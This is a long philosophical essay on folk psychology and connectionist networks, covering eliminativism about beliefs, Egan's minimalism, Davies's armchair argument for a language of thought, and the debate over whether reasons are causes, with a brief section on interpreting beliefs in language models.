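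The authors did not claim that human memory works like Network A. They thought it was too early to tell, and they knew that a reader certain that beliefs exist could instead conclude that the brain must work in some other way. They also limited the argument to networks meant as theories of thinking itself. A network that only describes the machinery that beliefs run on, as a circuit diagram describes what a word processor runs on, doesn't conflict with talk of beliefs.

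Ramsey and colleagues admitted that the fifth step was a judgement call. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were very wrong about the planets, but nobody infers that the planets they talked about did not exist. When chemists gave up the theory that heat was a fluid called caloric, however, they concluded that caloric did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and said only that the case of Network A looks more like that of caloric.

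They also considered that the network might store its propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. They conceded that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

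Some critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation instead of something in the weights, since "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern across the four hidden units. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that beliefs last even when nobody is thinking about them, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. The critics could say that the lasting belief is the network's tendency to produce the pattern. But Clouseau's belief about the train has to be able to have an effect without his belief about the hotel. Because the same weights and biases lie behind all of a network's tendencies, Ramsey and his coauthors could see no sense in which one tendency might have been at work while another was idle.

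### Spread out, but still a cause

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, agrees that people treat beliefs as inner causes and that they accept something like propositional modularity. She adds that hardly anyone can lose exactly one belief, since a man who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something. But she denies that ordinary people hold any view about how these inner causes are built. She calls her position minimalism.

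Egan first attacks the inference from step 2 to step 3. Concluding that a proposition had no effect because no separate part of the network represents it assumes that a representation must occupy a separate part to have effects. Ramsey and colleagues never argued for that assumption, and it isn't true of causes in general. For example, the noise of a football crowd can wake a baby, though no single voice in the crowd is the noise.

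This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that spread-out states can't cause anything, but a weaker one to Ramsey and colleagues, who objected that two states spread over the same weights can't act separately. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, tried to meet that objection with a small network of their own. They said that its representations were distributed and that one could still be active without the others. A defender of the original argument replied that the parts of this network that act separately are not truly distributed.

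Egan also argues that a belief could be a genuine cause even if connectionists found no use at all for states that represent single propositions. The belief would then be like the gene that geneticists say causes sickle-cell disease. The molecules that make up the gene may not form a significant unit in chemistry, and no chemical law mentions them as a group, but nobody concludes that the gene has no effects.

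She wrote that the gene had no biochemical description yet, when biochemists had already traced the disease to a single altered letter of DNA. This error doesn't affect her point about chemical laws. But the gene has a single location on one chromosome, so it is a better example of a cause that chemists have no special interest in than of a cause with no location.

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, had already complained that critics of everyday psychology expected it to fit lower-level science far too neatly. They were replying to Stich and the philosopher Paul Churchland. Like Egan, they insist that beliefs are real causes, and they reject Daniel Dennett's suggestion that beliefs are useful fictions for predicting behaviour. But they think a belief can be a real cause as long as it is some event in the brain, even if no law matches each type of belief with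 a type of brain event. They take this idea from Donald Davidson. Similarly, people have judged correctly for thousands of years, without help from physics, that a rock broke a pot.

Egan counts two other papers as defences of minimalism: Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's "In Defense of Folk Psychology" (1990) and Terence Horgan and George Graham's "In Defense of Southern Fundamentalism" (1991).

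### What six-year-olds know about beliefs

Egan supports her reading of folk psychology with developmental research, according to which children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven. Younger children often misjudge what other people believe, but Egan finds no evidence that this is because they know less about how minds are built. Six-year-olds don't know much about that either. They can say that a friend is looking in the wrong cupboard because he thinks the biscuits are there, without needing an opinion on whether his belief is a separate item in the friend's head.

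Adults seem much the same. Attribution theorists, the social psychologists who study how people explain behaviour, find that people cite beliefs and fears as causes, saying for example that someone isn't trying because he is afraid of failing, or that an athlete keeps going because she believes she is the best. Adults agree to a striking degree about who believes what, but they disagree about what beliefs are or have no idea. Egan says their explanations are consistent with beliefs being made of "mysterious soulstuff".

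Some philosophers doubt that "because" names a cause in such remarks. Egan sees no reason to think it works differently from the "because" in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". However, she has since allowed, in The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, that reasons and causes may be hard to separate cleanly in everyday practice.

The grammar of a report is a poor guide to the workings of the person it describes, which is a further reason for caution about Alice and Clouseau. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, points out that we can say "She saw the boat" or "She saw that the boat was approaching", yet nobody concludes that people have separate visual systems for objects and facts. He agrees that beliefs need some machinery to implement them, just as a payment needs paper or some other medium, but a person can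 report a payment correctly without knowing whether it went by cheque or by wire.

Research on children shows what someone needs to know to talk about beliefs. That is good evidence about what speakers commit themselves to, but much weaker evidence about what has to be true for them to be right, as the case of water and hydrogen showed.

### A robot run from Mars

Egan does think that one kind of discovery about people's insides would prove everyday explanations false. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a typical human while Martian scientists control its limbs and speech organs remotely. Its neighbours could predict its behaviour by supposing that it had beliefs and desires. They would still be wrong about why it acted, because no belief or desire of its own was responsible, and it may not have any. If most people were robots of this sort, most explanations of what people do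 would be false.

Egan is not a behaviourist, because in her view acting like a believer is not enough to make someone a believer. She also requires what she calls the autonomy condition, which is that no outside agent is manipulating the subject's motor and speech organs. She thinks courts already apply something like it. A court would not convict a man of murder if he killed someone while under a hypnotist's control and hadn't paid the hypnotist to arrange it. It would be more likely to blame the hypnotist.

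The condition rules out the robot but not Ned Block's machine with its list of prepared conversations, since nobody controls that machine while it talks. If the machine has no beliefs, it must be because it lacks inner states that play the causal roles of beliefs and desires. Egan does require such states, so minimalists need to say what playing those roles involves.

### This reason and not that one

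Suppose Alice says, "I came in to see my assistant, not to send e-mail." If minimalism required only that *something* inside Alice caused her to come in, her brain as a whole would satisfy it, and nothing would make the second half of her sentence true. For the sentence to be true, what led her to the office this morning must differ from what leads her there on a morning when she comes in for the e-mail. The process that brought her in this morning must have included her wish to see the assistant but not her wish to send e-mail.

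This requires something to be true of what goes on inside her, but it doesn't require her to store the two wishes separately. Suppose a pianist knows two waltzes and wakes the neighbours one night by playing one of them. Both waltzes depend on the same hands and strings and much of the same training, and an injured finger might spoil both. There is still a fact about which waltz woke the neighbours, because the pianist played only one.

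Egan allows for this when she distinguishes beliefs a person merely has from beliefs that are active at a given moment. She suggests that a network's connection weights and history of learning might explain the first, and its current pattern of activation the second. Alice's two wishes could then share every weight and still produce different patterns of activation on different mornings. Ramsey and colleagues had refused to identify beliefs with patterns of activation because beliefs last for years, but Egan sees no need to give the same account of lasting beliefs and active ones. She adds that theories on which beliefs are sentences in the head would probably need two accounts as well, because nobody has room to store a separate sentence for everything they believe.

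Network A can't show whether her suggestion would work, because nothing in it resembles what Alice went through that morning. It takes in one sentence, outputs one number, and keeps no trace of anything it processed earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the two main objections to the 1990 argument is that networks in which activity only flows forward are too weak to explain even short-term memory. A network that could model Alice would have to pass through a series of states before reaching a decision. Researchers could then ask whether any of those states concerned the assistant, and whether any concerned the e-mail.

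Suppose it turned out that whenever people have two sufficient reasons for doing something, both always contribute in the same way. Alice would still have beliefs and desires, and they would still have brought her to the office, but she would be wrong to add "not to send e-mail". So a discovery much less fantastical than the robot could falsify the many reports in which people name one reason and exclude another. "Because it is cheaper" would be less vulnerable to this discovery, since it doesn't exclude any other reason. Egan writes that nothing short of "fantastical scenarios" like the robot would clearly falsify folk psychology, which may be true of the practice as a whole.

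### When the other reason would have been enough

Alice's wish to send e-mail may have been a backup, like the travel adviser's bonus. If so, the inner-cause claim about her assistant is true, but the matching dependence claim is false.

The philosopher Andy Clark had hoped to use dependence to show that beliefs could cause actions even if the brain stores them as the networks do. In his view, we can say that a belief caused an action without finding a separate state for it, as long as the person would not have acted without the belief. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled whether or not she believed that cats have fur. For Clark, the belief about the crash was therefore a cause and the belief about cats was not, however thoroughly her brain mixes the two together.

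In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich replied with the example of Inspector Clouseau. The table shows what happens if each of Clouseau's beliefs would have been enough by itself, with the other as a backup.

| How Clouseau reached his conclusion | Without the train belief | Without the hotel belief | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the train, with the hotel belief idle | same conclusion | same conclusion | no conclusion |
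| From the hotel, with the train belief idle | same conclusion | same conclusion | no conclusion |
| From both | same conclusion | same conclusion | no conclusion |

The rows are identical, so Clark's test can't distinguish three histories that common sense treats as different. It also gives the wrong result in the first row, where the train belief was the cause even though Clouseau would have reached the same conclusion without it. Stich notes that such cases are ordinary, because people often have several grounds for a belief and several reasons for an action.

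One cannot repair the test by asking what would have happened if Clouseau had lacked the train belief *and the hotel belief had stayed idle*. This gives the right result in the first row, where he would have reached no conclusion. But anyone who asks this question must already know that the hotel belief was idle, which the test was supposed to reveal.

### Stich's second thoughts

Stich defended the argument against Clark but spent most of the same paper undermining its last step, from "people are badly wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". He had come to doubt that anyone could make that step. It requires an account of what a word like "belief" refers to when the theory it belongs to is mistaken.

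On one account, a word refers to whatever fits nearly everything that people say about it. A few mistakes about beliefs would then be enough to show that beliefs do not exist. But every theory probably contains a few mistakes, so this account would imply that almost nothing else exists either. On another account, which the philosopher William Lycan favoured, "belief" works like Putnam's "water" and refers to some real inner state, even if people have been wrong about most of its properties. Almost no discovery could then show that beliefs do not exist. But it is then hard to explain why phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, does not exist, since one could say that it was really oxygen and that earlier chemists were just very wrong about it.

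In 1990 Stich and his co-authors had suggested that the right account lay somewhere between these two. He now thought that no account was right for such cases. In his view, theories of reference are meant to capture people's intuitions about what words refer to, and people have no clear intuitions when a theory is bad enough. He asked readers to take a theory they trust, imagine its claims turning out to be false one after another, and consider at each stage whether its terms still refer to anything. He reported that most people who try this eventually have no clear opinion. He concluded that if everyday psychology is badly mistaken, "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. Stich admitted that he didn't have the data to prove this.

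He also thought the answer would hardly matter if there were one, because what people call "reference" is just one of many possible ways of pairing words with things. It stands out only because it happens to fit people's intuitions. Even if "believes" refers to nobody under that pairing, it will apply to plenty of people under a slightly different one.

This makes the slogan "there are no beliefs" much less alarming. But Alice's claim to have come in for one reason and not the other still requires some difference in what led her to the office, whatever "belief" turns out to refer to.

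### The argument and newer networks

*Folk Psychology, Eliminativism, and the Present State of Connectionism* (*Theoria*, Belgrade, 2021) reconsiders the 1990 argument for a newer type of network, long short-term memory networks. These carry information forward from one step of a sequence to the next, so the objection that Network A has no memory does not apply to them. The paper reaches a milder conclusion than the original argument did. It holds that connectionist cognitive science does not need folk psychology as a theory, but that people may go on using it elsewhere, especially in the humanities, provided that they treat it as a rule of thumb.

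Language models resemble Network A in at least one respect. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that they operate on continuous vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than on discrete propositions. The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) applies Churchland's picture of the mind to such systems. On that picture, a network learns something like a map with very many dimensions, on which similar things lie close together and a concept is a dense region. Such a map can contain much information about dogs without containing a list of facts about them.

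Some programs built around language models do keep such a list. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses "language agents", whose designers have them record beliefs and desires as ordinary sentences, and finds it "hard to resist the conclusion" that they have beliefs and desires in Jerry Fodor's sense. Deleting one line of text could make such an agent forget where the car keys are, and nothing else. Clouseau's case is harder to reproduce because the language model that reads the lines still works with vectors, so the presence of a sentence about the hotel doesn't show whether it affected the agent's conclusion.

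Other researchers look for beliefs inside the networks. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the goal of "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's main beliefs, goals and similar states. He expects to find active beliefs in the activations and lasting ones in the weights, which is close to the division that Ramsey and colleagues rejected and Egan defended. A successful log might also reveal the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said in 1990 would seriously undermine their argument.

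The Anthropic experiment in which researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" found activity that corresponds to Texas, but this is not enough to show that the model believes Dallas is in Texas, let alone that this belief, rather than something else, led to the answer "Austin". Chalmers distinguishes finding a concept from finding a belief. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition would not be enough, since the system might hold it as a goal or a mere supposition rather than a belief.

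Chalmers also thinks researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories, partly because he agrees with the Churchlands that the everyday terms are crude. He suggests starting with a broader class of states, in which even a thermostat could count as having a goal. By that standard, researchers will easily find some inner causes in a language model, but they will still have to work out which of them produced a particular answer.

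## Whether self-knowledge could reveal how the mind is built

The philosopher Martin Davies has argued that nothing can think without a certain inner organisation. If he is right, people may be able to learn something about how their own minds work just by noticing that they think, without the examination one would normally expect to need. Davies calls his argument "relatively non-empirical" because it relies mostly on reflection about what thinking is and very little on experiments.

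### Oscar, Elmer and the concept of a bachelor

If a woman learns that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors, she can infer that each is unmarried. Davies thinks both inferences come from a single capacity, her mastery of the concept of a bachelor, which would also let her draw the same conclusion about any other man she learns is a bachelor. He calls this the "neo-Fregean" conception of thought, after the logician Gottlob Frege, and regards it as part of common sense.

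We can compare her with a clerk who doesn't understand the word "bachelor" but has a box of cards. He reads on one card that if Oscar is a bachelor, he should answer that Oscar is unmarried. Another card has the same instruction for Elmer. The clerk gives the right answer about everyone named on the cards, but a different card explains each answer. If someone burned Elmer's card, the clerk would lose only the inference about Elmer.

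Davies rules out the clerk by requiring what he calls causal systematicity. A system is causally systematic with respect to a pattern in what it does, such as going from "X is a bachelor" to "X is unmarried", if it contains one mechanism that explains every step that fits the pattern. This mechanism must itself take the system from the first thought to the second. In a passage that Egan quotes, Davies says the mechanism cannot "merely figure as a component somewhere along the way". The clerk uses the same hands to fetch every card, but his hands don't explain why the answer for a bachelor is "unmarried".

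Davies argues that thinking requires concepts. Having a concept means drawing a whole family of inferences from a single capacity, which in turn means that one mechanism underlies them all. He concludes that a thinker must have mechanisms of this kind.

### From a common mechanism to a language of thought

If one mechanism handles Oscar, Elmer and everyone else, the thought that Oscar is a bachelor and the thought that Elmer is a bachelor must share some physical feature that triggers the mechanism. They must also differ in some other feature, which determines whether the conclusion is about Oscar or Elmer. Thoughts would then have reusable parts, much as sentences have words.

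This is how Davies arrives at the language of thought hypothesis, the view that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like inner symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of someone who believes that whales are mammals. According to the hypothesis, she has an inner sentence that combines a symbol for whales with a symbol for mammals. If she also has an inner sentence that means "Moby Dick is a whale", she can derive a third that means "Moby Dick is a mammal".

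William of Ockham developed a version of this idea in about 1323, and Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975. Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of his day needed such symbols. Better theories could therefore undermine his case. Davies's argument depends much less on the state of psychology. He called it "Aunty's own argument", after a conservative aunt Fodor had invented as an opponent.

A thinker need not have an inner sentence for every rule she follows. Daniel Dennett objected to Fodor with a story about a chess program. The designer of a rival program said that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program contained no such statement. The usual reply is that the program stores the positions of the pieces as symbols, but moves its queen early without consulting any rule about queens. Likewise, someone can infer "unmarried" from "bachelor" without an inner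 sentence meaning that all bachelors are unmarried. Davies calls this tacit knowledge of a rule.

Many connectionist networks seem to fail Davies's requirement. Paul Smolensky, who worked on such networks, admitted that they might represent coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar by patterns of activity that had only a family resemblance, with no single pattern for coffee in all three. In 1991 Davies concluded that if human brains work like this, people are not thinkers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by asking instead whether beliefs are separate states.

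*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that Davies was wrong about what networks can do and that some language models have tacit knowledge by his own standard. Budding draws on an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then adjusted its answers to related questions, saying, for example, that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. One edit changed many answers, which suggests that a common structure underlies them. Budding calls this evidence preliminary.

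### Knowing without looking

Budding had to rely on experiments that altered a model's internals. People could apparently answer the same question about themselves much more easily. M stands for mechanisms that work on sentence-like inner symbols.

1. I think.
2. If I think, then I have M.
3. So I have M.

I know the first premise without investigation, since wondering whether I think is itself thinking. If Davies's argument is good, I can work out the second premise by reflection. The conclusion follows, so it seems I can know without investigation that I have M.

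This seems absurd, because finding out whether people have M appears to require experiments, computer models and a long comparison of rival theories. If the reasoning works, Ockham could have settled the question in the fourteenth century without knowing anything about neurons.

Davies's *A principled solution to the problem of armchair knowledge* finds the same difficulty in arguments about water and colour. Beebee (2000) sets out the water argument in *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism*. Some philosophers influenced by Putnam hold that people can think about water only if their world contains it. I know that I am thinking about water, so apparently I can know, without looking, that my world contains it. *In the armchair, down and out* mentions further arguments that a thinker must have the right kind of history or belong to a community of speakers. The puzzle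 would therefore remain even if Davies were wrong about bachelors.

Few people would avoid this conclusion by denying that they think. In 1991 Davies was prepared to face the possibility that we don't, but he later wrote that we can't really stop describing one another as believing and wanting things. If science showed that people lack M, he said, we would have to revise our concept of thinking so that it still applied to us.

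### Asking less of thinkers

Egan rejects the second premise. She allows that ordinary people may trace the inferences about Oscar and Elmer to mastery of one concept, but says they have no view about what this mastery consists in. As far as common sense goes, it might involve "mentally grasping objects in Platonic heaven". She accuses Davies of building a theory of mental machinery into the concept of thinking. Since that theory belongs to the same computational picture of the mind as the language of thought, she is not surprised that Smolensky's networks don't fit it.

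This charge has some merit, because one capacity can depend on several mechanisms. A man may recognise his mother by her face and by her voice, and brain damage can destroy either ability while sparing the other, yet we say simply that he can recognise his mother. Perhaps he also infers "unmarried" from "bachelor" by different mechanisms on different occasions. But Egan's appeal to what ordinary people believe is less decisive, since thinking, like water, could have a requirement that they have overlooked.

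Davies argued that anyone who denies that thinking requires a particular inner organisation must accept behaviourism, the view that whatever acts like a thinker is one. Egan replies that her minimalism avoids this, because it doesn't count the robot controlled from Mars as a thinker, even though it acts like one.

A small version of the puzzle remains even on Egan's view. If I am a believer in her sense, then no Martian is controlling my limbs. I know by reflection that I have beliefs, so I seem to know by reflection that no Martian is controlling them. That conclusion is surely true, but reflection is a strange way to learn it.

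If Egan is right, we can infer from a true "I think it will rain" that the speaker has an inner state that can affect what she does. Cognitive scientists would have to determine whether this state contains anything like a sentence, and her knowledge of her own opinion doesn't help them.

### Accepting the conclusion

A bolder response is to accept that people can learn about their inner machinery by reflection alone. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, discussing the water version, suggests that the denial that anyone can know such things by reflection may be only an empiricist dogma. Some conclusions of this sort are harmless. Most people would agree on reflection that if they remember yesterday, something in them has lasted since then, and nobody thinks this needs an experiment.

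M is a much more specific requirement, so the second premise is easier to doubt. Someone who is certain that she thinks can't consistently be more confident that thinking requires M than that she has M. Suppose Davies's argument makes her 80% confident that thinking requires M, but the research makes her only 40% confident that people have M. She has to change at least one of these figures. It would often be reasonable to lower the first, since long philosophical arguments tend to contain mistakes.

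Even if she accepts the conclusion, her report that she thinks contributes very little to it. She has noticed that she is thinking, but she hasn't observed M, and a thought about trains would have supported the conclusion as well as one about rain. Everything specific about her inner mechanisms comes from the second premise. A listener who rejected Davies's argument could believe everything she said about her thoughts and still have no reason to believe in M.

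### The goal and the film set

Davies's own solution is to accept both premises and the inference, but deny that anyone can settle the question of M this way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. You see Jones kick a ball between two white posts while a crowd cheers, and conclude that he has scored a goal. If he has scored a goal, a football match is in progress. So a match is in progress.

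This reasoning is valid. But suppose you weren't sure whether you were watching a match or actors filming one. The kick and the cheering would look and sound the same on a film set, so they support the claim about the goal only if you already assume that there is a match. You can't then use the goal to show that there is one.

Much other reasoning doesn't have this problem. If you see Jones swallow twenty deadly nightshade berries, you can infer that he will soon die. You can see that he has eaten the berries without first assuming that he will die.

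Philosophers call whatever justifies a belief its "warrant", and say that in the football case the warrant fails to "transmit" from the premise to the conclusion. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part IV*, distinguishes transmission from closure, the weaker principle that the consequences of knowable premises are themselves knowable. Consistent with closure, you may know both that Jones has scored and that a match is in progress without having learned the second from the first.

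Davies suggests that a person who notices she is thinking takes for granted that her concept of thinking makes sense, though she doesn't seem to assume anything about mechanisms. He believes this concept implies both that we, at least, are thinkers and that thinkers have M. His argument is meant to bring out the second implication. If we turned out to lack M, the concept would imply both that we think and that we don't. Someone who accepts Davies's argument but doubts that she has M should therefore doubt whether "I think" is a coherent claim, so she can't use it to remove her doubt about M.

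McLaughlin objects that the general principle behind this solution rules out good reasoning. Roughly, the principle says that warrant doesn't transmit from an argument's premises to its conclusion if nobody could rationally doubt the conclusion while accepting that one premise makes sense and that the grounds for the others are good. Suppose you know that John is in the building and in pain, and infer that someone in the building is in pain. Nobody who accepts your grounds for the premise about John could rationally doubt this conclusion, so Davies's principle implies that you can't learn it this way, although you clearly can.

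This shows that Davies's principle is too broad, though it doesn't affect the football example. A person who doubts that anyone in the building is in pain can still find out by examining John, but a person who suspects a film set can't rule that out by watching the ball go in. A narrower principle, however, might not cover the case of thinking. Someone who doubts that she has M can still notice that she is wondering about it, and her doubt doesn't seem to weaken her evidence that she thinks.

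Other philosophers say that an argument can be unable to settle doubts about its conclusion and still justify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* attributes this view to some sympathisers of G. E. Moore, who tried to prove that an external world exists by pointing out that he had hands. If this view is right, someone who has never doubted that she has M might gain a reason to believe it from the armchair argument. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* calls Davies's later response to a related puzzle promising but incomplete.

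Davies's solution still leaves a difficulty, because he accepts that anyone with good reason to believe the premises is also justified in believing the conclusion. The football spectator has a ticket and a fixture list to support her assumption that there is a match, but a person reasoning from an armchair has nothing comparable to support the assumption that she has M. Davies can explain why her reasoning wouldn't convince a doubter, but it still seems odd that she may believe the conclusion before anyone has done the research.

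### When someone else says it

The football example fits a listener better than it fits the speaker. A customer who hears "I think the train is cheaper" is not aware of the adviser's thoughts and has to rely on the adviser's words and behaviour. Ned Block's conversation machine could produce the same words, so a customer who seriously wondered whether the adviser was such a machine couldn't find out by listening to the sentence again.

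A listener has reasons besides another person's words to believe that the person can think, such as their shared biology and similar upbringing. A computer program offers no such reasons, so evidence about how it works has to come from elsewhere. The speaker's sincerity doesn't provide that evidence. A sincere "I think" requires a speaker who has the opinion, so a listener who calls the remark sincere has already assumed that the speaker can think.

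## Whether giving a reason describes a cause at all

Egan disagrees with Ramsey and colleagues about what beliefs are like inside, but they agree that people who explain themselves by what they think and want are naming inner causes. By the early 1960s many philosophers thought this was a mistake. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" doesn't explain the kneeling by naming the decision as its cause. Most philosophers gave up this view after Donald Davidson attacked it in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Some still defend it, and its obvious attraction is that if reason reports don't describe causes, no discovery about the causes of behaviour can contradict them.

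### Showing what spoke for an action

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines asking someone why he knocked a cup off the table. He says that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He has named a mental cause but not a reason, because he had no reason for knocking the cup off.

Suppose we ask a man why he is moving his arm up and down, and he answers that he is pumping water into the house. His answer tells us what the movement is part of. We can keep asking why until he mentions something he sees as worth having. If someone says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything, we don't yet understand why he wants it. Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if this kind of "Why?" applies to it, and that a reason shows what the person saw in doing it.

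The adviser's answer fits this account well. The customer wanted to know what was good about the train and learned that it is cheaper, and neither of them seems to be discussing what happened in the adviser's brain.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that explaining an action by a motive describes how the person tends to act, and doesn't imply that an inner event came first and caused the action. He compared two explanations of why a glass broke. We can say that it broke because a stone hit it, which names the event that caused the breaking, or because it was brittle, which means that it would break if something hit it. Ryle thought that "he boasted from vanity" is like the second explanation. It means that the man boasted to a stranger and that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he gets the chance.

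Two arguments seemed to show that reasons couldn't be causes. The first, which Davidson traces to Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books*, is that people establish causes by gathering evidence from many cases, but the adviser can usually say why he recommended the train without gathering any. The second, the logical connection argument, is that a cause must be separate from its effect, but nobody can say what wanting to signal is without mentioning signalling. Keil recalls in *Making Something Happen* that the philosophers who denied that reasons are causes seemed to be winning when Davidson's paper came out.

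### Davidson's challenge

Davidson accepted much of what his opponents said, including that a reason shows us something the person saw, or thought he saw, in the action. He analysed such a reason into an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The adviser, for example, wants to save customers money and believes that recommending the train will do so. The attitude doesn't have to be a considered judgement. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

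Davidson also agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, and that whether a reason explains an action depends on how the action is described. In his example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He has done only one thing, but wanting light was his reason for flipping the switch and not for alerting the prowler.

But a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without doing it for that reason. Alice, for example, wanted to send e-mail on a day when she came in only to see her assistant. Or suppose an adviser knows that the train is cheapest and would like to save the customer money, but recommends it purely for a bonus. "Because it is cheaper" would make the recommendation look sensible and would fit his belief and attitude, but it would not be the reason he recommended the train.

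Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if the person acted *because* he had that reason. Anyone who denies that this "because" is causal has to say what else it is. Saying that a reason explains an action by placing it in a larger pattern isn't enough. Suppose a driver who is about to turn knows that he ought to signal, knows how to do it, and raises his arm. He might still have raised it only to wave to a friend. To exclude that case, the pattern has to include his raising his arm in order to signal, which is the relation we were trying to explain.

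Davidson replied to the logical connection argument that we often describe things by their causes. If we say that an injured man was burned, we imply that heat caused the injury, but heat still caused it. A connection between two descriptions doesn't prevent the things described from being cause and effect. In response to Wittgenstein's point about evidence, Davidson agreed that reason explanations don't essentially involve laws, but denied that this stops them from being causal.

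Causation doesn't fully mark the difference either, as Davidson later showed. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused the movement, and they would have made sense of it as an action, but he didn't let go for that reason. The attitudes have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is. His challenge is still a good one, but it supports his own answer less than it first appears to.

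### Answers that leave causes out

Davidson's argument depends on the lack of a good alternative to the causal view, so finding one would answer it. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that his opponents have found at least one, though he defends the causal view on other grounds. In his example, Amelie has two reasons to go to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol. The example raises the question of what makes meeting Carol her reason for going.

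Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro look for the reason that makes the most sense of the trip. But Capraru points out that people don't always act for their best reasons. A student who puts off an essay to watch television may have an excellent reason to rest, such as a doctor's advice, and ignore it. An account that always picks the reason that makes the most sense will make him seem more sensible than he is.

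Megan Fritts suggests that if Amelie wouldn't be going unless she were meeting Carol, then she is going because she is meeting Carol. Backup reasons pose a problem for this dependence claim. Fritts considers someone who sincerely says she is going to an egg stand to buy eggs for omelettes, but is really going because she fancies the person who runs it. One could object that she would still have gone for the eggs if she had known her crush would be away. Fritts replies that she wouldn't have, because the omelettes aren't what motivates her now, and her crush's absence alone wouldn't change that.

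Capraru answers with the example of a shopper who goes to the supermarket because avocados are 30% off on Thursdays. He also needs yogurt, which would have been reason enough to go, but he thinks of the avocados first and never thinks of the yogurt. Without the discount, he might well have thought of the yogurt and gone anyway, with nothing else about him having to be different. The same is true of the adviser whose bonus was only a backup. So Fritts's test can reject the reason someone actually acted on.

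George Wilson and Scott Sehon say that Amelie travels *in order to* meet Carol, and that nobody can reduce this purpose to anything more basic. They may be right that explanation has to stop somewhere, but "in order to meet Carol" is very close to what Davidson was asking them to explain.

Carl Ginet's answer is more informative. While she is travelling, Amelie intends to meet Carol *by* making this trip. She has no such intention about Steve. She may plan to see him while she is there, but that is different from making the trip as a means of seeing him. Ginet doesn't need to say that her intention caused the trip, only that it accompanied it. (He makes this claim about free actions and is willing to allow that reasons cause the others.)

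Ginet draws the distinction that Davidson asked for, and in ordinary cases he draws it correctly. Cases where an intention accompanies an action but has no effect on it are harder to judge. Suppose an adviser always names the top entry out of habit. Today he notices that the top entry is also the cheapest, and as he says "the train" he intends to save the customer money. Price seems to be his reason on Ginet's account. But habit had already settled what he would say, so most people would hesitate to accept "because it is cheaper" as the explanation. Ginet could insist that a reason is only what a person means to achieve, in which case the adviser's answer is true and the customer has misunderstood what it was about.

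Capraru has a further objection, which applies even if Ginet can handle such cases. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their behaviour from their reasons far better than chance. This is easy to understand if reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they never do. An earlier cause that produced both the reasons and the actions would also explain the match, but nobody has found one. If intentions cause actions and reasons do not, we still have to explain why people's intentions fit their reasons so well, and "because they form them in the light of their reasons" sounds like a causal answer.

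This is a strong argument that reasons cause actions, but whether people say so when they give their reasons is a separate question. Capraru distinguishes three claims. The first is that reasons cause actions, the second is that causing an action is what makes something the reason for it, and the third is that causation is part of our concept of acting for a reason. The success of our predictions directly supports the first. Capraru uses a similar argument for the second, since it would be odd if some non-causal mark of the real reason always coincided with causing the action. Neither argument establishes the third, which is the claim that bears on what a speaker means. For comparison, people who asked for a glass of water in 1700 weren't talking about hydrogen, even though water contains it.

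### Patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's view starts from prediction. In "True Believers" (1981) he imagines Martians who can predict everything that happens on Earth by tracking its particles. A human with them overhears a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, but only by an immense calculation, and they can't see how the human did it without one. Dennett says they have missed the pattern that people pick out when they talk about beliefs and desires.

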